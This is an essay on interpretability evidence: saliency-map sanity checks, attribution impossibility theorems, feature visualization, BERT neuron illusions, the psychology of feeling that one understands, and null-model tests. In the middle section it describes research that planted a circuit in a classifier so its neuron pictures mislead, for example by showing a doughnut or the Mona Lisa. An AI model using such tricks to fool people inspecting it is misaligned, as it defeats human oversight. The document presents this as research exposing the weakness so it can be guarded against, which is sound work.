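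Numbers also work best for choosing among a few known hypotheses, as when physicists use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a specific rival. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions, and no measurement designed to choose among the listed sources could have revealed the right one. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are still working out which hypotheses to consider, and that a single number carries too little information for that.

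They argue that a pattern that cannot be an artefact of the measurement or come from any other source must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. They call this the "signal of structure" and compare it to an informal version of statistical significance, in which the observer concludes that a pattern is too detailed to be noise. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, because a lens flare distorts an image but does not produce tissue divided into small compartments. His observation would be just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported only this one.

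Their example from neural networks is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. The weights that connect a curve detector in one layer to one of the same orientation in a later layer form a curve when plotted as a small image. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue over the interpretation, "but there's clearly something there".

This is a good argument, and it is closer to severe testing than it first appears, because such a pattern would almost never occur if the weights were noise. But it rules out only that hypothesis. A specific reading of the pattern has many other rivals, and the detail of the picture does not rule them out.

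### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Heatmaps are also detailed and plainly not noise. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the detail depends on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they remade the heatmaps and measured how much the new ones resembled the originals. They did the same with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal.

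In another experiment they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled examples right. Such networks memorise their examples and do no better than chance on new ones. They point out that a heatmap of a CT scan can't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses if it looks the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

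The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values in their maps broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph.

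The bird stays visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit appears in the map of any network. Adebayo and his co-authors confirmed the effect by multiplying an image by random numbers.

Some maps show outlines for a different reason. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at the edge of a wing, where different units are active. The outline therefore appears even without training. The researchers also ran a classical edge detector, which involves no network, and its output looked strikingly similar to several of the heatmaps. Leavitt and Morcos add that because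 edges also catch people's attention, such maps will tend to match human expectations whether or not they reflect the network.

### What later work found about heatmaps

The 2018 result did not settle which heatmaps to trust, partly because the test had faults. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method that draws pure random noise gets an excellent score, since two unrelated noise maps hardly resemble each other. They also argued that the maps from before and after scrambling should sometimes share some resemblance. When researchers scramble only the top layers, the lower layers still work, so if those layers ignore the grass in a photograph, the whole network ignores it both before and after scrambling. In networks with connections that skip over layers, scrambling one layer may barely change the output, and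 a faithful map should then barely change either.

Guided BackProp had failed the randomization test, but it beat the plain gradient when Binder's team covered parts of the image in the order given by each map and measured how the score fell. They conclude that nobody should use randomization as the sole criterion for keeping or discarding a method. But their argument about intact lower layers does not explain why Guided BackProp's maps persist when every layer is random. Outlines may often contain the useful evidence, so a method that mostly traces outlines could do well on the covering test even if its maps reveal little about the particular network.

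Researchers have moved towards using the test as one check among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to report at least one randomization check along with measures of faithfulness and stability, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings.

There is also a mathematical limit on what some maps can tell a reader. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete, meaning that the importance values add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for a baseline such as a blank image. Integrated Gradients is one and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, is another. A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

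f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method assigns the input an importance of 1 in both. Yet if the input rises slightly above 1, the output of f goes up and the output of g goes down, because the slope of g, 3 − 4x, is −1 at x = 1. Anyone who takes a positive importance to mean that more of this input gives more output will therefore be wrong about g. Bilodeau et al. prove that, for reasonably flexible classes of model and complete methods that also treat separate inputs separately, users can in general do no better than guess on questions such as whether raising an input raises the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. It is often better to change the input and run the model again.

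Recent experiments on medical scans show that a heatmap's plausible appearance is weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. On a scan with a malignant tumour, every method that explains a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion. They then removed patches of the scans in each map's order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, where lower is better. Removing patches in random order scored 0.512, while the two best methods scored 0.336 and the others 0.41 or more. This difference was not visible in the heatmaps of the lesion. Two methods with nearly equal scores also drew noticeably different maps of scans without a lesion.

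The numerical test's results depend on how the patches are removed. When the researchers painted the patches black instead of making the network skip them, random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely separated the two. Black squares are so unlike anything in a real scan that they probably disrupt the network wherever they fall. The classifier was also right on only 57 per cent of test scans, so the methods might rank differently with a more accurate one.

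People may even prefer the worse map. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one method highlighted tight patches around the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little beyond. When the researchers showed the network only the tight patches, its confidence fell by 97 per cent on average. The network used the whole hand, and the tight patches left out most of it.

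Measuring how well a heatmap overlaps with a doctor's outline of the relevant organ or lesion can be misleading, because a map that marks half of an image at random will cover about half of any outline. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that medical imaging researchers do not routinely correct for this chance overlap. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that maps from larger networks were not consistently better at picking out the object.

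For language models, a heatmap marks words instead of pixels. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined cases where a model preferred a wrong word over the right one. Some failures were clear from the heatmap, and others became clear only when the researchers traced influence through the model's internal layers. A substantial share of the failures on mathematics problems remained unexplained after both. Heatmaps can therefore help explain some failures, but a reader who has only the heatmap cannot tell whether a given failure is one of them.

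### The strongest response and the typical one

Pictures of neurons can mislead even when the optimization works perfectly, because they show the input that gives the strongest response, and in a space with many dimensions that input can be very unusual. We can calculate how unusual with the bell curve in a thousand dimensions, which Leavitt and Morcos use as a warning about intuition.

If the d coordinates of a point x are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density at x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. But the squared distance is the sum of d squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average, so it averages d, and for large d the distance is usually close to √d. For d = 1,000, the distance is about 31.6,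 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

The two facts fit together because there is so little room near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows like r^(d−1), so the probability of landing at that radius is proportional to

r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √(d−1), or 31.6 again. The density at the centre is e^500 times higher than at a typical point, a number with more than 200 digits. Even so, the chance that a random point lies within half the typical distance of the centre is less than one in 10^138. The single most probable point therefore resembles no sample that anyone will ever draw.

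*Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* (Huszár, 2017) argues that the image that most excites a neuron can look unlike the images the neuron detects. Suppose the brightness of each pixel is drawn independently from the same Gaussian, centred on mid-grey. A random sample looks like television static, but the single most probable image is a plain grey square. Suppose also that a neuron detects this kind of noise by firing more strongly the more probable an image is under the Gaussian. An optimizer searching for the image that most excites the neuron would return the grey square. Someone looking at that square would conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces, when it actually detects static.

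The picture is accurate, since the grey square does excite this neuron most. The mistake is to assume that the image that excites the neuron most is typical of the images it responds to. Huszár adds that if neighbouring pixels in the noise were correlated, making the static look blotchy, the most probable image could be the same grey square. Two neurons that detect visibly different textures would then have identical pictures.

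Huszár's neuron is hypothetical, and a neuron that fired only at the right distance from the centre would respond most strongly to static. But his example also counts against using optimized images to refute a claim. He warns that if a neuron's optimized image looks nothing like the photographs that excite it, the mismatch alone is no reason to think the photographs were misleading.

Before looking for the same gap in real networks, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) created it deliberately in *Don't trust your eyes*. They inserted a circuit of six units into a trained image classifier, one of which distinguished photographs from optimized pictures. The output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimized picture showed a doughnut. A variant of the circuit could make the pictures show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while reducing the network's accuracy only from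 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their main experiment used an unmodified Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations in every layer for optimized pictures of the class with those for photographs of it. A good picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. In the first two thirds of the network, activations for photographs of a class were about as dissimilar to those for its optimized pictures as to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

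This covers units in the final layer, where researchers know which class each unit stands for. It does not show that the picture of curve neuron 379, which is much earlier in the network, is misleading. For that neuron, the drawn arcs provided a check that the picture could not.

Geirhos and his co-authors also prove a general limit. Suppose someone knows which inputs excite a unit most and least, and how strongly it responds to each, and wants to predict its response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint will never be wrong by more than half the unit's range. No other way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because another function can always have the same extremes and behave differently in between. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions. It is again a worst case, and an actual neuron may be better behaved, but the pictures can't show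 whether it is. The team recommends using the pictures to explore and not to confirm.

### Lists of sentences that share a theme

Lists of the inputs that excite a neuron most can also mislead, even though they use real examples instead of artificial images. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, when they studied what the neurons mean in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran more than 160,000 questions from the website Quora through it and listed the sentences that excited neuron 221 most. The top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears.

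Then they tried sentences from Wikipedia, and the same neuron's top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the list.

To find out how common this was, two of the researchers judged each list of ten sentences without knowing how it was made. Some lists held the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, others held the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 lists held random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron lists, 82 per cent of the random-direction lists and 14 per cent of the random-sentence lists. Across the four collections of text, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct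 patterns.

The comparison with random sentences shows that the patterns were mostly real, but they were no evidence that the neuron had a special role, because random directions did equally well. A list with a clear theme is therefore a very lenient test of a claim about a single neuron.

Bolukbasi and his co-authors trace the illusion to the data, the model and the annotators. Each collection of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different place in each collection. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten most extreme ones will often be neighbours that share a theme, whatever the direction. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting about 0.6 patterns per list and another 1.6.

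They did find some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. BERT is old and small by current standards, and many researchers now label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The advice to test a label on several kinds of text still applies, since a feature's top examples also come from whichever collection the researcher chose.

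### Ruling out the other sources

Olah and Jermyn warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". They give saliency maps as an example of striking structure that does not count as evidence about the network, because most of it may come from the photograph. When several things interact to produce an image, they say, an observer has to consider each of them as a possible source of the structure before attributing it to the network.

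The structure in a heatmap can come from the photograph, the formula or the network's architecture, even before training. The theme in a list of sentences can come from the choice of text, and the look of a neuron's picture can come from the constraints used to make it presentable. Sometimes reasoning is enough to identify the source, as with the black background of a handwritten digit. More often, researchers had to remove or replace the suspected source and check whether the pattern remained, as Adebayo did with the weights and Bolukbasi with the text. Bolukbasi's test showed that Wikipedia sentences gave a different answer from Quora sentences, which studying the Quora sentences alone would not have revealed.

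The Mona Lisa in the altered classifier's pictures is too detailed to be noise, and it does come from the network, because Geirhos and his co-authors put it there. It meets the condition but still gives a false idea of how the units respond to photographs. So even a pattern that can only have come from the network may come from a part that does nothing on ordinary inputs.

The weights between curve detectors meet the condition more easily than anything else discussed here. The plot is made from the weights alone, without any photograph, text or optimizer. Training starts from random weights, and observers already know what a grid of random numbers looks like, so they have a comparison in mind before they see the picture. Hooke's book similarly opens with objects his readers already knew, the point of a needle and the edge of a razor. Most pictures in interpretability also reflect something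 besides the network, and separating the two usually takes an experiment.

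## Whether a sense of understanding counts as knowledge: philosophical accounts and experiments on people

When the photographs that most activate a neuron all contain arcs, people feel they know what the neuron does. They can feel this even when the neuron has no special role, since Bolukbasi's annotators saw themes in lists of sentences from random directions about as often as in lists from neurons. Philosophers of science disagree about how much weight to give this feeling, and psychologists have measured how often it misleads people.

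### The feeling that an explanation is right

People tend to accept an explanation when it feels right, and then they stop looking for others. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that this feeling is a poor sign of truth. Ptolemy thought it so clear that the earth lay at the centre of the universe that he saw no point in asking why heavy things fall towards the centre. Copernicus, who put the sun there instead, wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives. Both men were certain, so their certainty could not help anyone choose between their theories.

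Trout adds that people can know things without the feeling of understanding. In experiments he cites, people spent several days learning words spoken in different voices. They learned the voices without noticing, and later recognised words faster and with fewer errors when they heard them in the same voices.

Trout traces the sense of understanding partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one saw it coming. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they believed had not. Three to six months after the trip, 84 per cent of them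 showed the bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) add in *Hindsight bias* that people can mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for a sign that it was likely all along. Hindsight also leads people to focus on one cause and neglect other reasonable ones.

A researcher who labels a neuron after seeing the photographs that activate it most is in the same position. "Curves" then seems like the obvious prediction, although nobody made it beforehand, and the researcher may never consider another label, such as "clocks".

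Trout also blames overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of several causes of death was the most frequent, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but they were wrong 27 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were still wrong on 10 to 15 per cent of answers. Expertise does not prevent the bias, which physicists, economists and demographers have all shown when reasoning about their own subjects.

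None of these people were judging an explanation. Trout applies the results to explanations because he sees no reason why answers to "why" questions should be different. His view is plausible but needs its own evidence.

### Illusions of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people think they can explain things. In one of them, sixteen graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. The ratings fell, and they stayed low when the students answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

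People seem to be especially bad at judging their grasp of how causes fit together. When other participants rated their knowledge of capital cities and were then tested, their ratings fell less than ratings for devices did, and ratings of how well people knew a recipe or the plot of a film did not fall at all. A general tendency to overrate oneself therefore doesn't account for the result. People also overrated themselves more on devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can see how a thing works while looking at it mistake this for knowledge they have in memory.

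That is a worry for interpretability, which puts so much effort into making the parts visible. A circuit diagram may make readers overconfident in their understanding, as looking at a bicycle does. The experiment countered this by making people give the full explanation. Cammarata's team did something stricter when they set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, because a gap in their understanding would have produced a neuron that didn't work. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

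Irrelevant detail can produce the same unearned confidence. Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in 2008 with short descriptions of psychological findings. One described the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Some participants read a good explanation, that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view, and others read a bad one that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations of each kind also included the claim that brain scans pointed to a region involved in self-knowledge, which did not improve the logic.

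Weisberg's team gave good and bad explanations, some with an irrelevant mention of the brain, to 81 people without training in neuroscience, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Mentioning the brain made the novices and students more satisfied, especially with the bad explanations. It did not make the experts more satisfied, and it lowered their ratings of the good explanations.

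The experts' result is encouraging for people who know a field well, but those experts could draw on established knowledge about what brain scans can show. Interpretability researchers often don't yet know which internal details of a network are relevant, so they are less able to spot a useless one.

### A drive to explain, and a skill in using theories

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a reason why people have a feeling of understanding that misleads them so often. In a chapter of *Explanation and Cognition* (Keil and Wilson, eds., 2000), she argues that explanation is to theory formation as orgasm is to reproduction. An unexplained event leaves people with an uncomfortable "hmm", and finding a cause brings a pleasant "aha" that keeps them forming theories about the world. People can enjoy an "aha" over a false theory, just as sex does not always lead to children, but the drive only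 has to lead them to true causes often enough to be worth having.

On Gopnik's account, the feeling of understanding should count as some evidence in the kinds of surroundings that shaped it, such as when a child works out which string moves a toy and can pull the string to check. Nothing in that history would make the feeling reliable about directions in a thousand-dimensional space.

The philosopher Henk de Regt wants to keep understanding central to science. In *Making sense of understanding* (2004), a reply to Trout, he argued that understanding depends on what scientists can do with a theory rather than on how it makes them feel. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates this view and tries it out on nine disciplines. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on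 an *intelligible* theory, agrees with the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists when it has qualities they value for making it easier to use.

The argument for requiring intelligibility starts from the premise that a theory does not produce explanations by itself. Scientists have to build a model of the phenomenon they want to explain, and decide what to idealise and what to leave out. Neither the theory nor the data determines those choices, so scientists need a theory they can work with.

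De Regt also offers a test that he considers sufficient but not necessary. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The test is objective in that anyone can check whether the scientist gets the consequences right. It would also suit the work on neuron 379. A researcher to whom "curve detector" is intelligible should be able to predict, before running anything, that rounding off an angle will raise the activation and that turning the arc upside down will lower it.

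De Regt's *Visualization as a tool for understanding* uses the history of quantum mechanics to argue that understanding does not require a picture, though one may help. De Regt and colleagues give a present-day example from astrophysics, where some scientists understand a simulated star by imagining how it evolves and others prefer a mathematical derivation. By this standard, people might understand a neuron even if nobody can draw its function.

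The easiest explanation doesn't necessarily give the most understanding, either. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner separate how easy a model is to understand from how much it helps people understand the thing it models. In their view, a model that is hard to interpret can be the more informative one. For example, "detects curves" is easier to grasp than the continuous loop that Fel's team found, but the loop may help people understand the network better.

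A review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects that just-so stories, made up after the fact to fit what people already know, could meet his conditions of being intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. The story that neuron 379 detects clocks would have met all three for someone who had seen only the photographs that activated it most. The review adds that de Regt treats agreement with the evidence as a value that scientists may weigh differently, which makes such stories harder to exclude.

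Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, draws on several philosophers' accounts to list stricter conditions for understanding, and none of the conditions involves feelings. To understand why something is so, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it, which includes inferring what would happen in a similar but different case. The clock story fails the correctness condition, and it also fails the reasoning condition because it gives the wrong prediction for a bare arc.

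Trout, Gopnik and de Regt all leave room for intuition as a guide. Trout retells the story of Kekulé's vision of dancing atoms. On his view, the vision could only suggest a structure for chemists to test, and a chemist satisfied with it might stop there. The drive to explain that Gopnik describes would make the feeling of understanding weak evidence at best, and only in familiar surroundings. De Regt makes intelligibility a condition of understanding, but he adds two others because an intelligible theory can still conflict with the evidence. Whether a researcher finds a claim about a neuron intelligible depends on the researcher's skills, so it is almost no evidence about the neuron.

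Trout and de Regt therefore disagree less than they appear to. Trout replied to de Regt that his own criticism was aimed only at counterfeit understanding and that he had never dismissed the genuine kind. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two at opposite ends of one spectrum. It holds that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions, but differ on whether it is an objective property of a person or varies with context. On both views, understanding should be measured by performance.

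### When an expert's intuition is reliable

Some people's intuitions count as evidence. Experienced nurses have noticed that premature babies were developing infections before blood tests came back positive, and fire commanders often choose a good course of action without comparing alternatives. Gary Klein studied experts like these, while Daniel Kahneman studied intuitions that fail. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when intuition is reliable.

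Kahneman and Klein adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of what usually went with it before. This can work only if the surroundings are regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly do not, and their experience makes them more confident without making them much more accurate. Kahneman and Klein agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is no guide to whether these conditions have been met.

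Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

Interpretability meets the condition of regularity fairly well within one network, where experiments can be repeated exactly. The regularities may not carry over to a network with a different design, or to the same network on a different kind of text. The themes of BERT's neurons, for example, changed with the kind of text.

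Whether people who study neural networks can get the feedback that reliable intuition requires depends on the claim. Someone who guesses how strongly neuron 379 will respond to a drawing can check the guess in a fraction of a second, and can do so a few hundred times a day. Trout mentions a study in which persistent, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he doubts that working scientists ever get anything similar. For guesses like these, people who study networks could get it. A researcher who had made and checked such guesses for months, as Cammarata and his colleagues nearly did, might deserve to be believed about when a curve neuron will fire, even without giving reasons.

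A claim about what the rest of the network does with the neuron is harder to check, because there is no answer key for what a circuit is "for". Ablation gives quick but unclear feedback, because the resulting number can have several explanations, as the case of the backup neurons showed. A researcher who labels a neuron from its top images and stops there gets no feedback at all. One who then checks the label by searching for more images that fit it gets feedback about as poor as the typhoid doctor's.

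In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman observes that anaesthetists can develop intuition more easily than radiologists, because anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists learn little about whether their diagnoses were right. Reading heatmaps is more like radiology in this respect, so years of experience may show only that someone has looked at many of them. An expert's good intuition about one kind of question is also little evidence that their intuition will be good on another, and people do not notice when they move from one kind to the other.

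### Whether explanations help people predict a network

Philosophers and psychologists thus both suggest measuring whether an explanation lets people predict something they could not predict before. Researchers have tested heatmaps and pictures of neurons this way.

In 2017 Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether people could predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question, and guessed either whether the network would answer correctly or what its answer would be. They got better at this after a modest number of examples with immediate feedback. Some also saw heatmaps over the photograph and the words of the question, or the network's confidence in its leading answers, but these did not improve their predictions.

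Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that heatmaps slightly improved people's predictions of what an image classifier would recognise in new photographs. They first showed 64 people photographs that the classifier had got right and wrong, with heatmaps for only some of them. Participants who saw heatmaps predicted correctly about 61 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the others. The heatmaps helped people notice particular features that the classifier responded to, but that knowledge was of limited use in predicting what it would recognise in new photographs.

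Leavitt and Morcos suggest that heatmaps might fail to help because they look meaningful to people but have little to do with the network. Alternatively, some maps may accurately show where the evidence is without showing what the network will predict. A map might mark the wheel of a car, for example, but not show whether the network will classify it as a car or a bus. The two experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they are clearer evidence against the maps' usefulness than against their accuracy.

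The studies of neuron pictures are more tightly controlled. In 2021 Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested units in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Participants studied pictures that excite a unit strongly and pictures that excite it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. After studying optimized pictures of the kind Olah's team introduced, people were correct 82 per cent of the time. After studying ordinary photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had intended as a baseline, they were correct 92 per cent of the time, and were also faster and more confident.

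Suppose, to get a feel for these numbers, that people either know the answer or toss a coin. If they know it in a fraction k of cases, their accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

If people guessed between two options whenever they didn't know the answer, 82 per cent correct means that they knew it in 64 per cent of cases, and 92 per cent correct means that they knew it in 84 per cent. With only one picture to learn from, the scores dropped to 65 per cent for optimized pictures and 73 per cent for photographs, which means that people knew the answer in 30 and 46 per cent of cases.

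This is evidence that the pictures inform people, and it counts against the more sweeping forms of scepticism. Confidence also tracked accuracy, since people were both surer and more accurate with the photographs. But the task was easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, and a vague idea of what activates the unit is enough to tell extremes apart. The task provides little evidence about the middle of the range, where the responses to most photographs lie.

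Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues then set a harder task. Optimized pictures are supposed to show what *causes* a unit to respond, and someone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. The researchers took a photograph that excites a unit, covered one square patch or another, and asked people which patch changed the activation more. People shown no explanation of the unit were right 60 per cent of the time. Optimized pictures raised this to 68 per cent, and other aids, such as photographs from the dataset, raised it to 66 to 67 per cent. The participants included both experts and people recruited online.

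By the same rough formula, people knew the answer in 20 per cent of cases without help and in 36 per cent with optimized pictures. Their unaided score shows why such experiments need a group that sees no explanation. People can often guess that covering the dog will matter more than covering the lawn, and without that group their correct guesses would have looked like an effect of the pictures.

People have not found units in more capable networks easier to predict. In 2023 Zimmermann and two colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on units in nine vision models that differed in size, design and amount of training data. No model's units were easier to predict than those of InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and units in some newer designs were harder. Single units may be the wrong thing to explain in the newer models, and a better choice of what to explain could reverse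 the result.

The experiments are also all limited in that they measure whether people can anticipate an activation or an output, which people can do with a rule of thumb unrelated to the mechanism. Successful prediction is good evidence of understanding only when the test includes cases for which rival explanations predict different results.

### Whether people can understand what networks learn

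People can also have knowledge without understanding, a situation that became common in mathematics in 2026. In October OpenAI released a large set of new results by an AI model, many of them in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, call such results verified but not yet understood. Even a mathematician who goes through such a proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds without learning why. De Regt and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary proofs from explanatory ones, which also show why a theorem is true. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check more cases than anyone could read, mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could follow it,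 whereas some of the new proofs may come without a strategy that any person understands. With a checker, nobody needs a sense of understanding to know that a result is true, but researchers have no such checker for claims about the inside of a network.

Heidari and Mohseni treat turning a verified result into an understood one as research in its own right. Interpretability depends on a similar hope, that people can come to understand the concepts that matter to a network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In their account, a network uses some concepts that people don't have but could learn with effort and good teaching. This hope would fail if the network also used what they call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which no explanation could convey to a person.

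The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, if the system belongs to a suitable class. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the field cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they offer no argument that it is. They ask others to define the class and to prove or refute the principle.

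They compare it to a basic idea in the theory of computation, that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal explainers in the same way. But a person with the weights could imitate the network with pencil and paper, given a few million years, without understanding it. Explanatory Optimism requires that short explanations exist, and a person's ability to follow a long calculation does not show that they do.

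The network that adds using waves is encouraging, since researchers did come to understand it. They could do so because mathematicians had worked out the concept they needed, the Fourier transform, two centuries earlier. The network was also very small, and researchers tend to publish the cases they manage to understand.

Intuition-based methods make the principle look better supported than it is. If people keep only the neurons whose pictures make sense to them, every neuron they describe will have a human concept attached, however many alien concepts the network contains. The number of striking examples therefore doesn't help estimate what proportion of the network people can understand. Estimating that would require choosing neurons at random, or better, choosing behaviours at random, and reporting how often nobody could explain them.

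Even then a failure would not refute the strong form, which is the claim that a suitable explanation exists, because somebody might still find one. Popper regarded unrestricted "there is" statements of this kind as unempirical. Researchers could make the weak form testable by fixing beforehand how long an explanation may be, how much time people get to learn it, and how well they must then predict the network on new cases.

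They would also have to say what "most" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, while someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much more precise one. If nearly all of a network's ordinary behaviour were explained, it could satisfy the weak principle for the first person but fail it for the second because of one rare behaviour that nobody understood.

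## Evidence from controls: networks with nothing to find and networks with a known answer

To measure how often a test accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, researchers use systems for which they already know which claims are true, because nobody knows this about an ordinary network.

A *null model* is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism a claim is about, most often the same network with random weights. If a method still detects the mechanism there, that is a false positive, and repeating the test shows how often these occur. The opposite control is a system with a deliberately built-in mechanism, which shows how often the method finds a mechanism that is present. Both controls are necessary because a method could pass the first by never detecting anything and the second by detecting every possible mechanism.

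### The null test step by step

Adebayo and his co-authors used scrambled networks to see whether heatmaps changed. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues turn the same idea into a statistical test for any method whose results can be scored:

1. Choose a number that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe it could be accuracy on examples held back from its training, and for a circuit how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour.
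2. Run the method on the trained network and record the number.
3. Make B copies of the network with fresh random weights and run the whole method again on each.
4. Count the random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If training had made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101, so a result this extreme would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 random networks and just under 0.05 with 20.

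The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A fair comparison trains a separate probe on each random network, because there is no reason to expect a probe fitted to one set of weights to work on another. A researcher who trained one probe on the real network and applied it to the random ones would see it fail, and would mistake its failure for evidence that the real network was special.

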